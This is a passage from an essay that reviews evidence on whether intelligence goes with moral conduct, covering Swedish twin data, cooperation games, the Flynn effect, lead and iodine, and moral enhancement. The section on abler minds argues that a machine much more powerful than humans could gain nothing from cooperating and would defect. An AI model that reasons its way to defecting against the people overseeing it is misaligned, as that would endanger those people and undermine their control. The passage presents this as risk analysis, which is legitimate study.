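| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

The effect on voting fell by almost two-thirds, so most of the simple correlation between ability and voting probably comes from things twins share. The effect on charity fell less. More able men also earn more, but adjusting for income, education and family situation changed the twin results only slightly.

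Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives the figures for all men as 40, 31 and 14 per cent, and quotes Erixson as saying that higher intelligence "increased" the likelihood of each behaviour. In the abstract of their published paper, Elinder and Erixson (2025) write more cautiously of results "suggesting a direct impact". Even this may be too strong, because they identified twins as men with the same parents born in the same quarter of the year. Many pairs must therefore have been fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other brothers. Yoon-Mi Hur (2020) concluded from a study of Nigerian twins that shared genes entirely explain the link between ability and prosocial behaviour. If the same genes affect kindness and ability separately, making people more intelligent by other means, such as better schooling, might not make them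 kinder.

The three behaviours are also rough measures of concern for others, and Elinder and Erixson don't claim that people do them mainly to benefit others. For example, a man may vote to lower his own taxes, and their definition of an eco-friendly car includes cars that can run on ethanol, whatever fuel the owner uses. They did find that more able men described themselves as more altruistic, but this survey covered only 581 men, and self-described altruism rose by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability.

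We should be a little wary of that kind of self-description. In a meta-analysis of 66 studies with 46,265 participants, more intelligent people scored higher on personality tests when they were applying for something, such as a job, but not otherwise, probably because they were better at working out which answers would impress. Elinder and Erixson's respondents weren't competing for a job, but the meta-analysis shows that intelligence can help people seem good when they have something to gain.

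### Games played once

Laboratory games give researchers more control over what people stand to gain, but the results conflict. Elinder and Erixson list four studies in which more intelligent players gave less, three in which they gave more, and two that found no link.

The answer can also depend on how ability is measured. In *The Higher the Cognitive ability of, and/or the Younger, the Dictator*, Ogawa, Kawamura and Matsushita had 520 Japanese adults play the dictator game, and those with higher cognitive ability kept more for themselves. Smith, Yamada and colleagues found that American students with higher scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance test, gave more in the dictator game, while students with higher college grades gave less. But in a second set of choices, for smaller sums, the students with higher grades were more generous.

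In *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (2013), Kanazawa and Fontaine found that more intelligent people were more likely to defect (refuse to cooperate) in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. They think more intelligent players more easily grasp that in an anonymous experiment, unlike in most of human life, nobody can hold a selfish choice against them later.

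Other experiments change how much people think instead of comparing people of different ability. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies, tested the idea that people learn to cooperate because it usually benefits them, and that deliberation makes them notice when it won't. On average, encouraging people to deliberate reduced cooperation in games where cooperating couldn't benefit them later. The language models that Li and Shirado tested also cooperated less when they had to reason before playing.

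More thought seems to make people less generous to strangers in some games but more honest in others. In the meta-analyses in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, encouraging people to rely on intuition raised the odds of lying by nearly half when the victim was abstract, such as an experimenter's budget. It made no significant difference when the lie would hurt a particular person. In a different meta-analysis, *Personality attitude and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020), the traits most closely linked to cheating at college were impulsivity, morality and a tendency to justify bad behaviour. Two of these concern what students value or excuse, and clever students may be especially good at thinking of excuses.

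### Why foresight favours cooperation

Cooperation can become worthwhile when the same two players meet repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, $R$ is the reward each player gets if both cooperate, and $P$ is the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets the temptation payoff, $T$, and the other gets the sucker's payoff, $S$. The payoffs satisfy $T>R>P>S$.

Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ that the players will meet again, and that the other player will cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Always cooperating with her earns $R$ in every round, or $R/(1-\delta)$ on average. Defecting at once earns $T$ in the first round and $P$ in every later one. Cooperating is at least as good if

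$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting today, and the denominator is the drop from today's gain to what he will get once trust is gone. The economist Garett Jones stresses that players who cooperate for this reason can be entirely selfish.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, used a game with $T=50$, $R=48$, $P=25$ and $S=12$. The threshold is therefore

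$$\frac{50-48}{50-25}=0.08$$

so even an 8 per cent chance of another round can be enough to sustain cooperation. In their main treatment the chance was 75 per cent, which gives an average of four rounds. Two players who always cooperate then earn 192 points each on average. A player who defects from the start against someone who never forgives him earns only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

That calculation assumes the player knows how the other will respond. If he thinks she is equally likely to retaliate only after a defection or to defect from the beginning, he risks getting the sucker's payoff in the first round. The same comparison then gives a threshold of

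$$1-\frac{R-P}{T-S}=1-\frac{23}{38}\approx 0.39$$

which is still well below 0.75. So even quite suspicious players had good reason to cooperate.

### Smarter groups

Proto and colleagues tested students' intelligence, split them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and had the members of each group play repeatedly against one another. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally at first, but the higher-scoring groups moved towards almost full cooperation, while the lower-scoring groups cooperated less over time.

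Cooperation would have earned everyone more points, but the low-ability groups failed to keep it up. Proto and colleagues suggest that members of these groups more often failed to follow a strategy they had already understood. They compare this with an experiment by Duncan and colleagues, who showed people pairs of letters and numbers. Participants were told to read out letters on the right, and to switch to the left when an occasional minus sign told them to. People with lower scores tended to ignore the sign, though they could state the rule when asked. Similarly, a player in the repeated game can know that she ought to cooperate and still take 2 extra points now, which may lose her 23 points in each later round.

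If this explanation is right, ability should matter less when players have no such temptation. In the stag hunt, also in the experiment, a player whose partner is cooperating loses immediately by not cooperating. Proto and colleagues did find that intelligence had its strong effect in games where players must weigh a short-term gain against a long-term loss.

Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, didn't have the same lasting effect. When Proto and colleagues grouped students by this trait, the more agreeable groups cooperated more, but only for a while. Kindness apparently can't sustain cooperation if people can't respond sensibly to someone who defects.

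The more intelligent students' cooperation also depended on what they stood to gain. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, a later experiment on cooperation, notes that in an early version of the study, the more and less intelligent groups didn't differ significantly when another round was less likely. It also describes research by Yamagishi and colleagues in which people who chose selfishly tended to have higher IQs. Their psychological profiles suggested that they might be selfish only when they expected no later consequences.

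Proto and colleagues discuss a trust game that shows the same tendency in more detail. One player sends money to another, who can then send some back. Burks and colleagues found that more intelligent first players sent more. More intelligent second players returned more than others did after a large transfer, but less after a small one. This is a good way to encourage generosity in others, but it doesn't show that they cared more about the other player.

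Several other studies suggest that a group's ability matters more than one member's. A meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas at American colleges found that students cooperated about 5 to 8 per cent more for every extra 100 points in their college's average SAT score, according to *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*. This compares colleges, which differ in many ways besides test scores. But in an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, described in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, a player's own ability didn't predict whether he would cooperate over ten rounds, while a pair's average ability did predict how much the two cooperated.

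A later study, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), compared groups of students of mixed ability with groups separated by ability. The mixed groups cooperated more overall and had higher average earnings. Less able students earned more in mixed groups than in separated ones, but more able students earned less. The more able students therefore benefited the others at some cost to themselves, though they hadn't chosen to make that sacrifice.

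Telling players about each other's ability can undo some of the benefit. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that disclosure reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more able players had less trust in partners of lower ability. They also used a game in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. When the outcomes weren't very unequal, more able players who knew their partner's ability tried to force their preferred outcome, which reduced coordination.

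### Prejudice, bias and moral expertise

Studies often find that people with lower cognitive ability are more prejudiced, but this depends partly on which groups the researchers ask about. In *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice*, Brandt and Crawford (2016) used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans and asked about a wide range of groups. People with lower ability were more prejudiced against groups that Americans see as liberal or unconventional and whose members they see as having little choice about belonging, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher ability were more prejudiced against groups seen as conservative, conventional and freely chosen, such as Christian fundamentalists. Overall, people with lower and higher ability showed about the same amount of bias.

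If it is worse to dislike people for their ethnicity than for their beliefs, as some readers will think, then the more intelligent participants behaved somewhat better. But they still disliked people for belonging to a group, which we might not expect if intelligence made people more tolerant in general.

Ability doesn't reliably prevent political bias either. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More patients got better with the cream, but the recovery rate was higher without it (84 per cent, compared with 75 per cent). Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same kind of table labelled as evidence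 about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In this version, numerate participants did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so highly numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than less numerate ones did.

Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment with an analysis plan they had published in advance, and didn't confirm that numerate people are more biased. We therefore shouldn't conclude that cleverness makes political bias worse. The original experiment does show how it could, since only people who can do the calculation can choose to do it just when they dislike the quick answer.

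Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, used a questionnaire to measure moral intuitions, including how strongly people endorse care, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. People with higher cognitive ability endorsed all the measured values less strongly, including care. Caring less about suffering sounds worse than caring less about purity, which may be harmless or even good. But agreeing strongly with a statement about compassion isn't the same as being compassionate, and careful thinkers may avoid the ends of a rating scale because they can think of exceptions.

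In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists, who reason about morality for a living, with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects on behavior such as voting, replying to students' emails, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. The ethicists generally behaved no better. About 60 per cent of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of those professors, a difference that could be due to chance.

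This is evidence about expertise rather than intelligence, since Schwitzgebel and Rust didn't test anyone's IQ, and professors in every subject are probably well above average. It also isn't a direct test of whether studying ethics improves people, because ethicists might have behaved worse without it. But it counts against the idea that skilled moral reasoning reliably produces better conduct by itself.

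### From people to much abler minds

Some people think the findings on crime and charity show that the orthogonality thesis is misleading. No correlation among humans can refute the thesis itself, which is only about what is possible. But they argue that if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, more intelligent people wouldn't be less violent and more generous. They conclude that we should expect the same tendency in artificial minds until someone gives us a reason not to.

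A common reply compares minds with rockets. Large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but this does not mean that a hastily built rocket a hundred times larger than any before it would be safe. The defender can fairly answer that engineers test large rockets more thoroughly because losing one costs more, while nobody tests clever people more thoroughly than others. Anyone who denies that the correlation between intelligence and good behavior extends to machines should explain why it exists among humans.

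One explanation is that more intelligent people respond better to incentives that most people face. They usually have more to lose by going to prison, and they may be better at foreseeing that a fight could put them there. This fits the game experiments well, since smarter players cooperated more when the future mattered and often less when it didn't. It explains charity less well, because Swedish donors still ended up poorer even though the government refunded a quarter of some gifts.

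For charity, the better explanation is that ability helps people act on a concern they already have. Suppose that the help a person gives is

$$H=c\,A\,M$$

where $A$ is ability, $M$ is concern for others and $c$ is a positive constant. If nearly everyone has some concern, $M$ is positive and abler people will help more. For a mind with no concern, $M$ is zero and extra ability makes no difference. For a mind that enjoys cruelty, $M$ is negative and extra ability makes it worse. A study in which almost everybody has a positive $M$ would find that intelligence goes with kindness in all three cases, because it would never meet the other two.

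Elinder and Erixson describe a rival explanation by the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggested that ethical reasoning may be a side effect of highly developed intelligence. If reasoning itself leads people to help strangers, it might lead a machine to help them too. To test the two explanations against each other, researchers would need people who are intelligent but lack ordinary concern for others, and people with psychopathic personalities come closest. Frisell and colleagues mention in passing clinical studies suggesting that, among people with such personalities, higher intelligence may go with *more* violence. That would fit a low or negative $M$ and would be hard to explain on Singer's view, but the evidence is thin.

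Whichever explanation is right, the data cover a small range of intelligence. The top category of the Swedish test begins at an IQ of about 126, so a good engineering student and the most brilliant person in the country fall into the same category. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, a study of Finnish men born in 1987, found that offending fell in a mostly straight line as intelligence rose, with signs of a curve at the lowest and highest levels. No straight line could continue forever. In Elinder and Erixson's data, each standard deviation adds about 7 percentage points to a man's chance of giving to charity, starting from about 17 per cent at the average. On that trend, everyone with an IQ above about 275 would be certain to give, but we can't learn how such a person would behave by extending the line that far.

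Conviction rates also measure how many people did harm, but not how much harm they did. If more intelligent people commit fewer crimes but some can do far more damage, a more intelligent population could have fewer criminals and still be in more danger. The average rate of offending would hardly matter if there were a single superintelligence.

The argument from foresight may reverse when one side is much more powerful. In the game that Proto and colleagues used, cooperation was worthwhile because a player who defected would later earn 25 a round instead of 48. Suppose a machine played for the same payoffs, but we could punish it so little that it would still earn 47 a round after we stopped cooperating. The chance of another round needed to make cooperation worthwhile would rise from 0.08 to 2/3. If the machine could earn 48 or more without us, cooperation would never be worth more to it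 than defection, however likely it was to meet us again, and better foresight would help it see this sooner.

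## What happened where a population's test scores rose

Comparing brothers shows how men with higher and lower scores differ at one time, but not what happens when everyone's scores rise. During the twentieth century, scores rose in nearly every country that kept records. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it internationally in the 1980s.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by an average of 0.28 IQ points a year. Testers reset the average to 100 with each new test, so the rise appears only when later generations take an old test. At that rate, someone with an average score in 1909 would get about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Most people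 in 1909 weren't intellectually disabled, and James Flynn, after whom the rise is named, initially argued that it was too large to be a real gain in intelligence.

The pace of the rise varied widely. Scores rose by less than one point a decade in the early years, 7.2 points a decade from the 1920s to 1935, 2.1 from then until 1947, 3 until 1976, and 2.3 after that. Scores on fluid tests, which ask people to reason about unfamiliar problems such as continuing a series of numbers, rose by 4.1 points a decade. Scores on crystallized tests, which ask for knowledge such as vocabulary or capital cities, rose by 2.1 points a decade and almost stopped rising after 1987.

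### Where scores have fallen

Scores have since fallen in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

One suggested cause of falling scores is that less able parents have more children, so each generation inherits slightly less ability, and that better schools and food hid this for a while. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea on Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, nearly all of whom took an ability test for military service. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. If the cause were genetic, scores should fall between families but not between brothers, because younger brothers don't, on average, inherit worse genes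 than older ones.

The fall did appear between brothers. Before adjustments, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, found that it was much smaller than the fall between families. The two matched after they adjusted for changes in how younger sons fared, the tendency of a top scorer's brothers to score closer to average, and the growing number of men with no score, whose brothers tended to score low. The exact match depends on these adjustments, but a genetic decline wouldn't have produced any fall between brothers. They also found that less able men were having fewer children than others. They don't know what caused the fall.

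Part of the decline may come from a change in what the test measures. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, Norwegian scores fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary. Storsve and colleagues blamed the fall in arithmetic on digital devices that do people's sums for them, and the fall in vocabulary on a test full of outdated words. Young men who don't know those words haven't necessarily become worse at thinking.

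### Were these gains in general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this *g*, or general intelligence. A simple model of a person's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i=\lambda_i\,g+s_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on general intelligence and $s_i$ is skill at that test alone. If only $g$ rises, each score should rise by $\lambda_i\,\Delta g$, so a test with a $\lambda$ of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a $\lambda$ of 0.4.

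Pietschnig and Voracek found the opposite. They classed crystallized tests as the most dependent on *g* and fluid tests as the least, and scores rose most on the fluid tests. They concluded that *g* hadn't risen. Among earlier studies, one found larger gains on tests that depend more on *g*, some found no relationship, and others found smaller gains. Pietschnig and Voracek's conclusion also depends on how they classified the tests. Many psychologists have treated Raven's Progressive Matrices, a fluid test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, as one of the best single measures of *g*. If those psychologists are right, the large gains on fluid tests are harder to dismiss as unrelated to *g*.

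Some of the gain probably comes from guessing. People taking multiple-choice tests have become more willing to guess, especially on hard questions, which raises their scores but not their ability. But scores were already rising before such tests were common, and substantial gains remain when researchers correct for guessing.

By 1994 Flynn thought that people had become better at a particular kind of abstract problem-solving but not more intelligent as such. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats a similar warning from Dworak and colleagues, that a younger generation isn't smarter in practice just because it outscores an older one on the same test. If everyone in a town took up chess, the town would get better at chess, but its doctors might be no better at diagnosis.

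The link between ability and crime in Sweden comes from differences in general ability between people. A population that improved mainly at abstract puzzles might not get the same benefit in conduct, if there is one.

### The moral Flynn effect

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the gains may have made people morally better. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argues that violence has declined over the long run and suggests that a "moral Flynn effect" is one of the reasons. According to a review quoted by Big Think, his argument is that better abstract reasoning lets people step back from their own experience and their group's point of view. They can then think about right and wrong in universal terms, which leads them to better moral commitments, including avoiding violence.

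A landowner might believe that his servants should obey him. Stated abstractly, his rule is that people born to the right parents may command everyone else. He would reject that rule if he had been born a servant, and someone used to reasoning about hypothetical cases is more likely to notice this. Big Think reports that Pinker describes people in earlier eras who thought of other groups as subhuman as suffering from "moral stupidity".

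Pinker says only that the idea "is not crazy". Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* argues more confidently that people's improved abstract reasoning has also improved how they reason about morality. To follow the Golden Rule, for example, people have to imagine being on the receiving end of an action and work out how it would feel.

Pinker's argument doesn't need *g* to have risen, because abstract reasoning is the skill that improved most. His argument is weaker where it moves from seeing another person's point of view to caring about it. As the essay in Reason notes, the Golden Rule is thousands of years old, and people who knew it also slaughtered neighbouring tribes. They understood the rule but applied it to very few people. Pinker could reply that abstract reasoning leads people to extend the rule to strangers. He would then need evidence that people who reason better treat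 strangers better, and the evidence on individuals is mixed.

### Does the timing fit?

Some of the changes Pinker wants to explain happened before IQ tests existed. Britain, for example, abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, seventy years before the first test. Abstract reasoning may have been improving then too, as more people learned to read, but nobody tested it.

The Second World War followed the fastest gains on record, which is evidence against the idea that a population becomes gentler as its scores rise, but it isn't decisive. Most of Pietschnig and Voracek's samples were children and teenagers, whereas most of the leaders who started the war had grown up before 1914. Wars also depend on a few people's decisions and on the weapons they have, so a population could become gentler on average and still kill more people.

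The war years also suggest that peace may raise test scores. Gains slowed sharply during those years, and Pietschnig and Voracek propose hunger and stress as possible reasons. If they are right, high scores and low violence would occur together even if intelligence did nothing to prevent violence.

Murder rates are a better test, since murder depends on many people's conduct. American scores rose by about 3 points a decade, or 6 points between 1960 and 1980. If the link Frisell and colleagues found when comparing Swedish brothers is entirely causal and also applies to gains over time, a 6-point gain would reduce the share of men convicted of violence by roughly 15 per cent, for example from 5.5 to about 4.7 per cent. Instead, the American murder rate roughly doubled over those two decades. It then fell by more than half between 1989 and 2014, when scores were probably rising no faster.

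The moral Flynn effect might still have been at work, because whatever doubled the murder rate could easily have masked a 15 per cent reduction. But an effect of that size can't be the main explanation for how the murder rate changed in those decades.

Norway, where men born in 1991 scored lower than men born in 1975, offers a more promising test. If rising scores make people less violent, the men born in 1991 should be somewhat more violent than they would have been with the earlier scores. Researchers could test this by comparing brothers, but Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied the men's scores and did not examine their conduct. Even if the younger brothers were more violent, whatever lowered their scores might have affected their behaviour directly.

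### Wealth, courts and other causes

Pinker attributes the decline in violence to other causes besides reasoning. Scaruffi (2014), in *On Steven Pinker's "The Better Angels of our Nature"*, lists courts, commerce, cosmopolitanism and feminism among the changes that Pinker thinks rewarded people's peaceful tendencies over their violent ones. *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review of Pinker's book in The New Atlantis, adds that he looks for forces outside the individual because the decline is too recent for people's evolved nature to have changed.

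Several of these forces could also raise test scores. A country that gets richer can pay for police and courts, which discourage violence, and for schools, which improve scores. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains where income per person grew faster, on every kind of test except tests of fluid intelligence. They also mention reports that people in some populations have become more agreeable and conscientious. Better reasoning could have caused these changes in personality, or smaller families and safer childhoods could have caused both the changes and the better reasoning.

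To separate these explanations, researchers need cases in which scores rose for some people and not for others, for a reason unrelated to how those people already behaved. A list of everything that changed in the twentieth century would not be enough to tell the explanations apart.

### Iodine in salt

The mineral iodine is necessary for a child's brain to develop normally, and in some parts of the United States the soil and water contain little of it. Producers began adding it to salt in 1924, and within a short time iodized salt was in use across the country. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used this change as a natural experiment. They compared people born before and after it, in places that were naturally rich or poor in iodine. If $Y$ is the average outcome for each group, the estimated effect is

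$$(Y_{\text{poor, after}}-Y_{\text{poor, before}})-(Y_{\text{rich, after}}-Y_{\text{rich, before}})$$

Anything that changed everywhere at once, such as better schools, cancels out. Feyrer and colleagues estimated that iodine raised IQ by about one standard deviation, or 15 points, in the quarter of the population that had been most deficient. Averaged over the whole population, that is nearly 4 points, which they describe as roughly a decade's worth of the Flynn effect.

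The study used military records, including which recruits went to the Air Corps, which favoured men with high test scores. The IQ gain is therefore inferred from where the army sent people, not from comparing test results directly. The study also found a large increase in deaths from thyroid disease, mostly among older people who had lived with too little iodine for decades.

The iodine studies didn't measure crime, honesty or generosity. The gain in test scores was large and depended on where and when people were born, so comparing the same groups' criminal records would be a good way to study conduct. It wouldn't isolate the effect of intelligence, though, because iodine also affects physical health, and people who got more of it early in life went on to earn more and do more demanding jobs.

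### Removing lead

Lead damages the developing brain, and researchers have measured its effect on behaviour as well as on test scores. Countries that stopped using leaded petrol and paint greatly reduced children's exposure, and some researchers have claimed that this reduction explains up to 90 per cent of the later fall in violent crime.

Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, combined 542 estimates from 24 studies to check. They suspected publication bias, meaning that results showing an effect were more likely to be published. Nobody expects lead to *reduce* crime, so a researcher who finds that it does may assume that something went wrong and never write it up. But even if lead has a small harmful effect, chance should produce some results in the wrong direction, especially in small studies. One of their tests fits the equation

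$$\hat\theta=\theta+\beta_F\,\hat\sigma+\text{error}$$

to all the estimates. Here $\hat\theta$ is a study's estimate and $\hat\sigma$ is its margin of uncertainty. If $\beta_F$ is positive, less certain studies report larger effects, which is what we would see if their small and negative results had gone missing. Setting $\hat\sigma$ to zero leaves $\theta$, the effect that a perfectly precise study would find.

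Higney and colleagues found signs of bias with every method they tried, and most simple corrections brought the average effect close to zero. They then also allowed for differences between the studies, such as whether researchers had adjusted for income. They tried all 524,288 combinations of these differences because they didn't know which to include. The average partial correlation between lead and crime was 0.16, which is small. Among the seven studies that used natural experiments or similar methods to rule out other causes, it was 0.01.

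For some studies they could also calculate an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1 per cent change in lead. It averaged 0.11. The typical American child's blood lead fell by 88 per cent between 1976 and 2009, so they estimated that this reduced murder by 0.11 × 88, or about 10 per cent. Since the murder rate fell by 54 per cent, lead would explain a little under a fifth of the fall. But multiplying like this is accurate only for small changes. If each 1 per cent cut in the remaining lead reduced the remaining murders by 0.11 per cent, the total reduction would be about 21 per cent. In the published version of the paper, according to Higney (2023) in *Life Unleaded*, the elasticity is 0.09 and lead explains between 7 and 28 per cent of the fall in murder.

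These estimates rely partly on studies that didn't rule out other causes, because too few of the better studies reported enough detail to calculate the elasticity from them alone. Poor families are more likely to live with old paint and near heavy traffic, so some of the apparent effect of lead may be the effect of poverty.

Suppose that removing lead did reduce crime. Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that removing it raised American IQs by 4 or 5 points. If we again treat the link between Swedish brothers as causal, a gain of that size would reduce the number of men convicted of violence by about a tenth, which is close to Higney and colleagues' 10 per cent. The match proves very little, because lead also makes children more aggressive and impulsive, and either change could lead to crime in someone whose IQ stayed the same. For example, an impulsive boy may throw a punch even though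 he knows he will regret it.

Higney and colleagues tried to use the type of crime to tell which of these mechanisms was responsible, but the estimates for different crimes weren't reliable enough. Lead should mostly increase violence if it works by making people aggressive, but should increase theft more if it works by harming their education and job prospects.

Even the effect on learning is hard to measure. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children’s Learning*, estimated it after correcting for publication bias, but none of the studies they combined was an experiment. Higney's thesis has better evidence from Glasgow, where a change in water treatment reduced the lead that pipes released. He compared siblings who went to school before and after the change. Results improved in areas with many lead pipes and stayed the same in areas with few,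 as we would expect if lead was responsible. That part of the thesis didn't look at conduct.

### More years at school

Pupils with higher scores tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison can't show whether school raises scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies that dealt with this problem, with more than 600,000 participants. Some studies adjusted for people's earlier scores. Some compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. Others used changes in the law. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory school in the 1960s, at different times in different municipalities. Brinch and Galloway compared men from different places and estimated that each extra year raised their IQ by about 3.7 points.

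Across all the studies Ritchie and Tucker-Drob analysed, an extra year of school raised IQ scores by 1 to 5 points, and the gain lasted into old age. They call education the most consistent and durable way yet found to raise intelligence. They measured intelligence by test scores and didn't study conduct.

In *The Effect of Education on Crime* (2004), the economists Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti used changes in American school-leaving laws to show that more schooling made people less likely to be arrested or imprisoned. But they thought higher wages could account for a good part of this, because someone with a decent job has more to lose. School also changes whom teenagers spend time with, and keeps them off the street while they are in class. Any of these effects could reduce crime even if school taught nothing that an IQ test measures.

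Put simply, an intervention changes conduct by

$$\Delta C=a\,\Delta I+b\,\Delta X$$

where $\Delta I$ is the change in intelligence and $\Delta X$ is the change in everything else, such as impulse control or income. A study of one intervention can measure $\Delta C$ and $\Delta I$, but it can't work out $a$ without also knowing how much the other changes contributed. Comparing interventions would help. If iodine and schooling raised scores equally but only schooling reduced crime, we would have a good reason to think that higher scores weren't what reduced it. For that comparison, someone would first have to find out what iodine did to crime.

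### Why not compare countries?

The best-known list of national IQs, in Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), covers 185 countries, but Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 of them. They estimated the other 104 from neighbouring or similar countries. Neighbours also tend to resemble each other in wealth, disease and war, so a correlation between average IQ and peacefulness across all 185 countries would partly reflect how Lynn and Vanhanen filled the gaps.

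The real test results aren't much easier to compare. One country's average may come from a national sample of conscripts, and another's from a few hundred children at schools near a university. The Flynn effect also means that if two equally able populations took the same test 30 years apart, the one tested later would score about 8 points higher at the worldwide rate. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how fast scores were rising in each country, and the rates vary enormously. In rural Kenya, scores rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, so an average from 1984 would have been roughly 25 points too low by 1998. Yet Kenya was one of only three African countries for which Pietschnig and Voracek had a separate record of change over time.

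Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell what causes what. National test scores are lower where infectious disease is more common, perhaps because fighting infection uses energy that a child's body would otherwise use to build its brain. A civil war spreads disease, closes schools and leaves children hungry. A country that had just been through one might well have low scores and a lot of violence, even if its people had been as intelligent as their neighbours before the war.

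## The dispute over deliberately making people smarter

Health officials promoted iodized salt to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, and any gain in intelligence was a side effect. People might one day use drugs, brain implants or genetic changes to raise intelligence deliberately, and by much more. Those who debate whether that would be good mostly agree that it would speed up science, but disagree about what humanity would do with the results.

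### Is it easier to do harm than good?

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement, or making people smarter, is dangerous unless people also become morally better. They claimed that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. Science keeps increasing the harm that one person or a small group can do, for example with an engineered virus. Among billions of people, a few will want to cause such harm, and cognitive enhancement would give them the means sooner. Persson and Savulescu therefore called for research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They thought any safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

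Suppose that $N$ people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small, independent chance $p$ of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does it is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a million and a thousand people have the means, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. If ten million people have the means, it is over 99.99 per cent, although nobody has become any worse. Moral enhancement that halved $p$ would then only bring the chance down to about 99.3 per cent, and getting it down to 1 per cent would take a thousandfold reduction in $p$.

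In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris (2010) similarly objects that the treatment would have to reach everyone, and even then would only reduce malevolence. He also rejects the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that the gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a few minutes, and that hardly anyone saves 32 lives so quickly. Harris answers that Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger, overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board, and that vaccination wiped out smallpox.

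Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that people can rescue others only when they come across an emergency, whereas anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that covered every country, but terrorists could start an epidemic by releasing the virus in major airports. Persson and Savulescu seem right that people get the chance to kill more often than the chance to save lives.

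Their second argument is weaker. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs every card to stay up but falls if one is removed. So, they argue, a killer takes away someone's whole future, while a rescuer provides only one of the many things that future depends on. But they define harming or benefiting someone as making her worse or better off than she would otherwise have been. Suppose a woman would live another forty years if she didn't drown. Drowning her takes those years from her and pulling her out of a river gives them to her, so by their own definition the harm and the benefit are equal.

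### Would better thinking be enough?

Harris thinks that cognitive enhancement, along with education and upbringing, is the best moral enhancement available. Racists, for example, usually hold false beliefs about other groups, and better reasoning can correct these. Persson and Savulescu agree that better reasoning helps, but say that someone can know racism is wrong and still react with hostility, especially when resources are scarce. Harris expects gains in moral competence to improve conduct, while Persson and Savulescu think people mainly lack moral motivation. The ethics professors who condemned eating meat but ate it anyway are some evidence for Persson and Savulescu's view.

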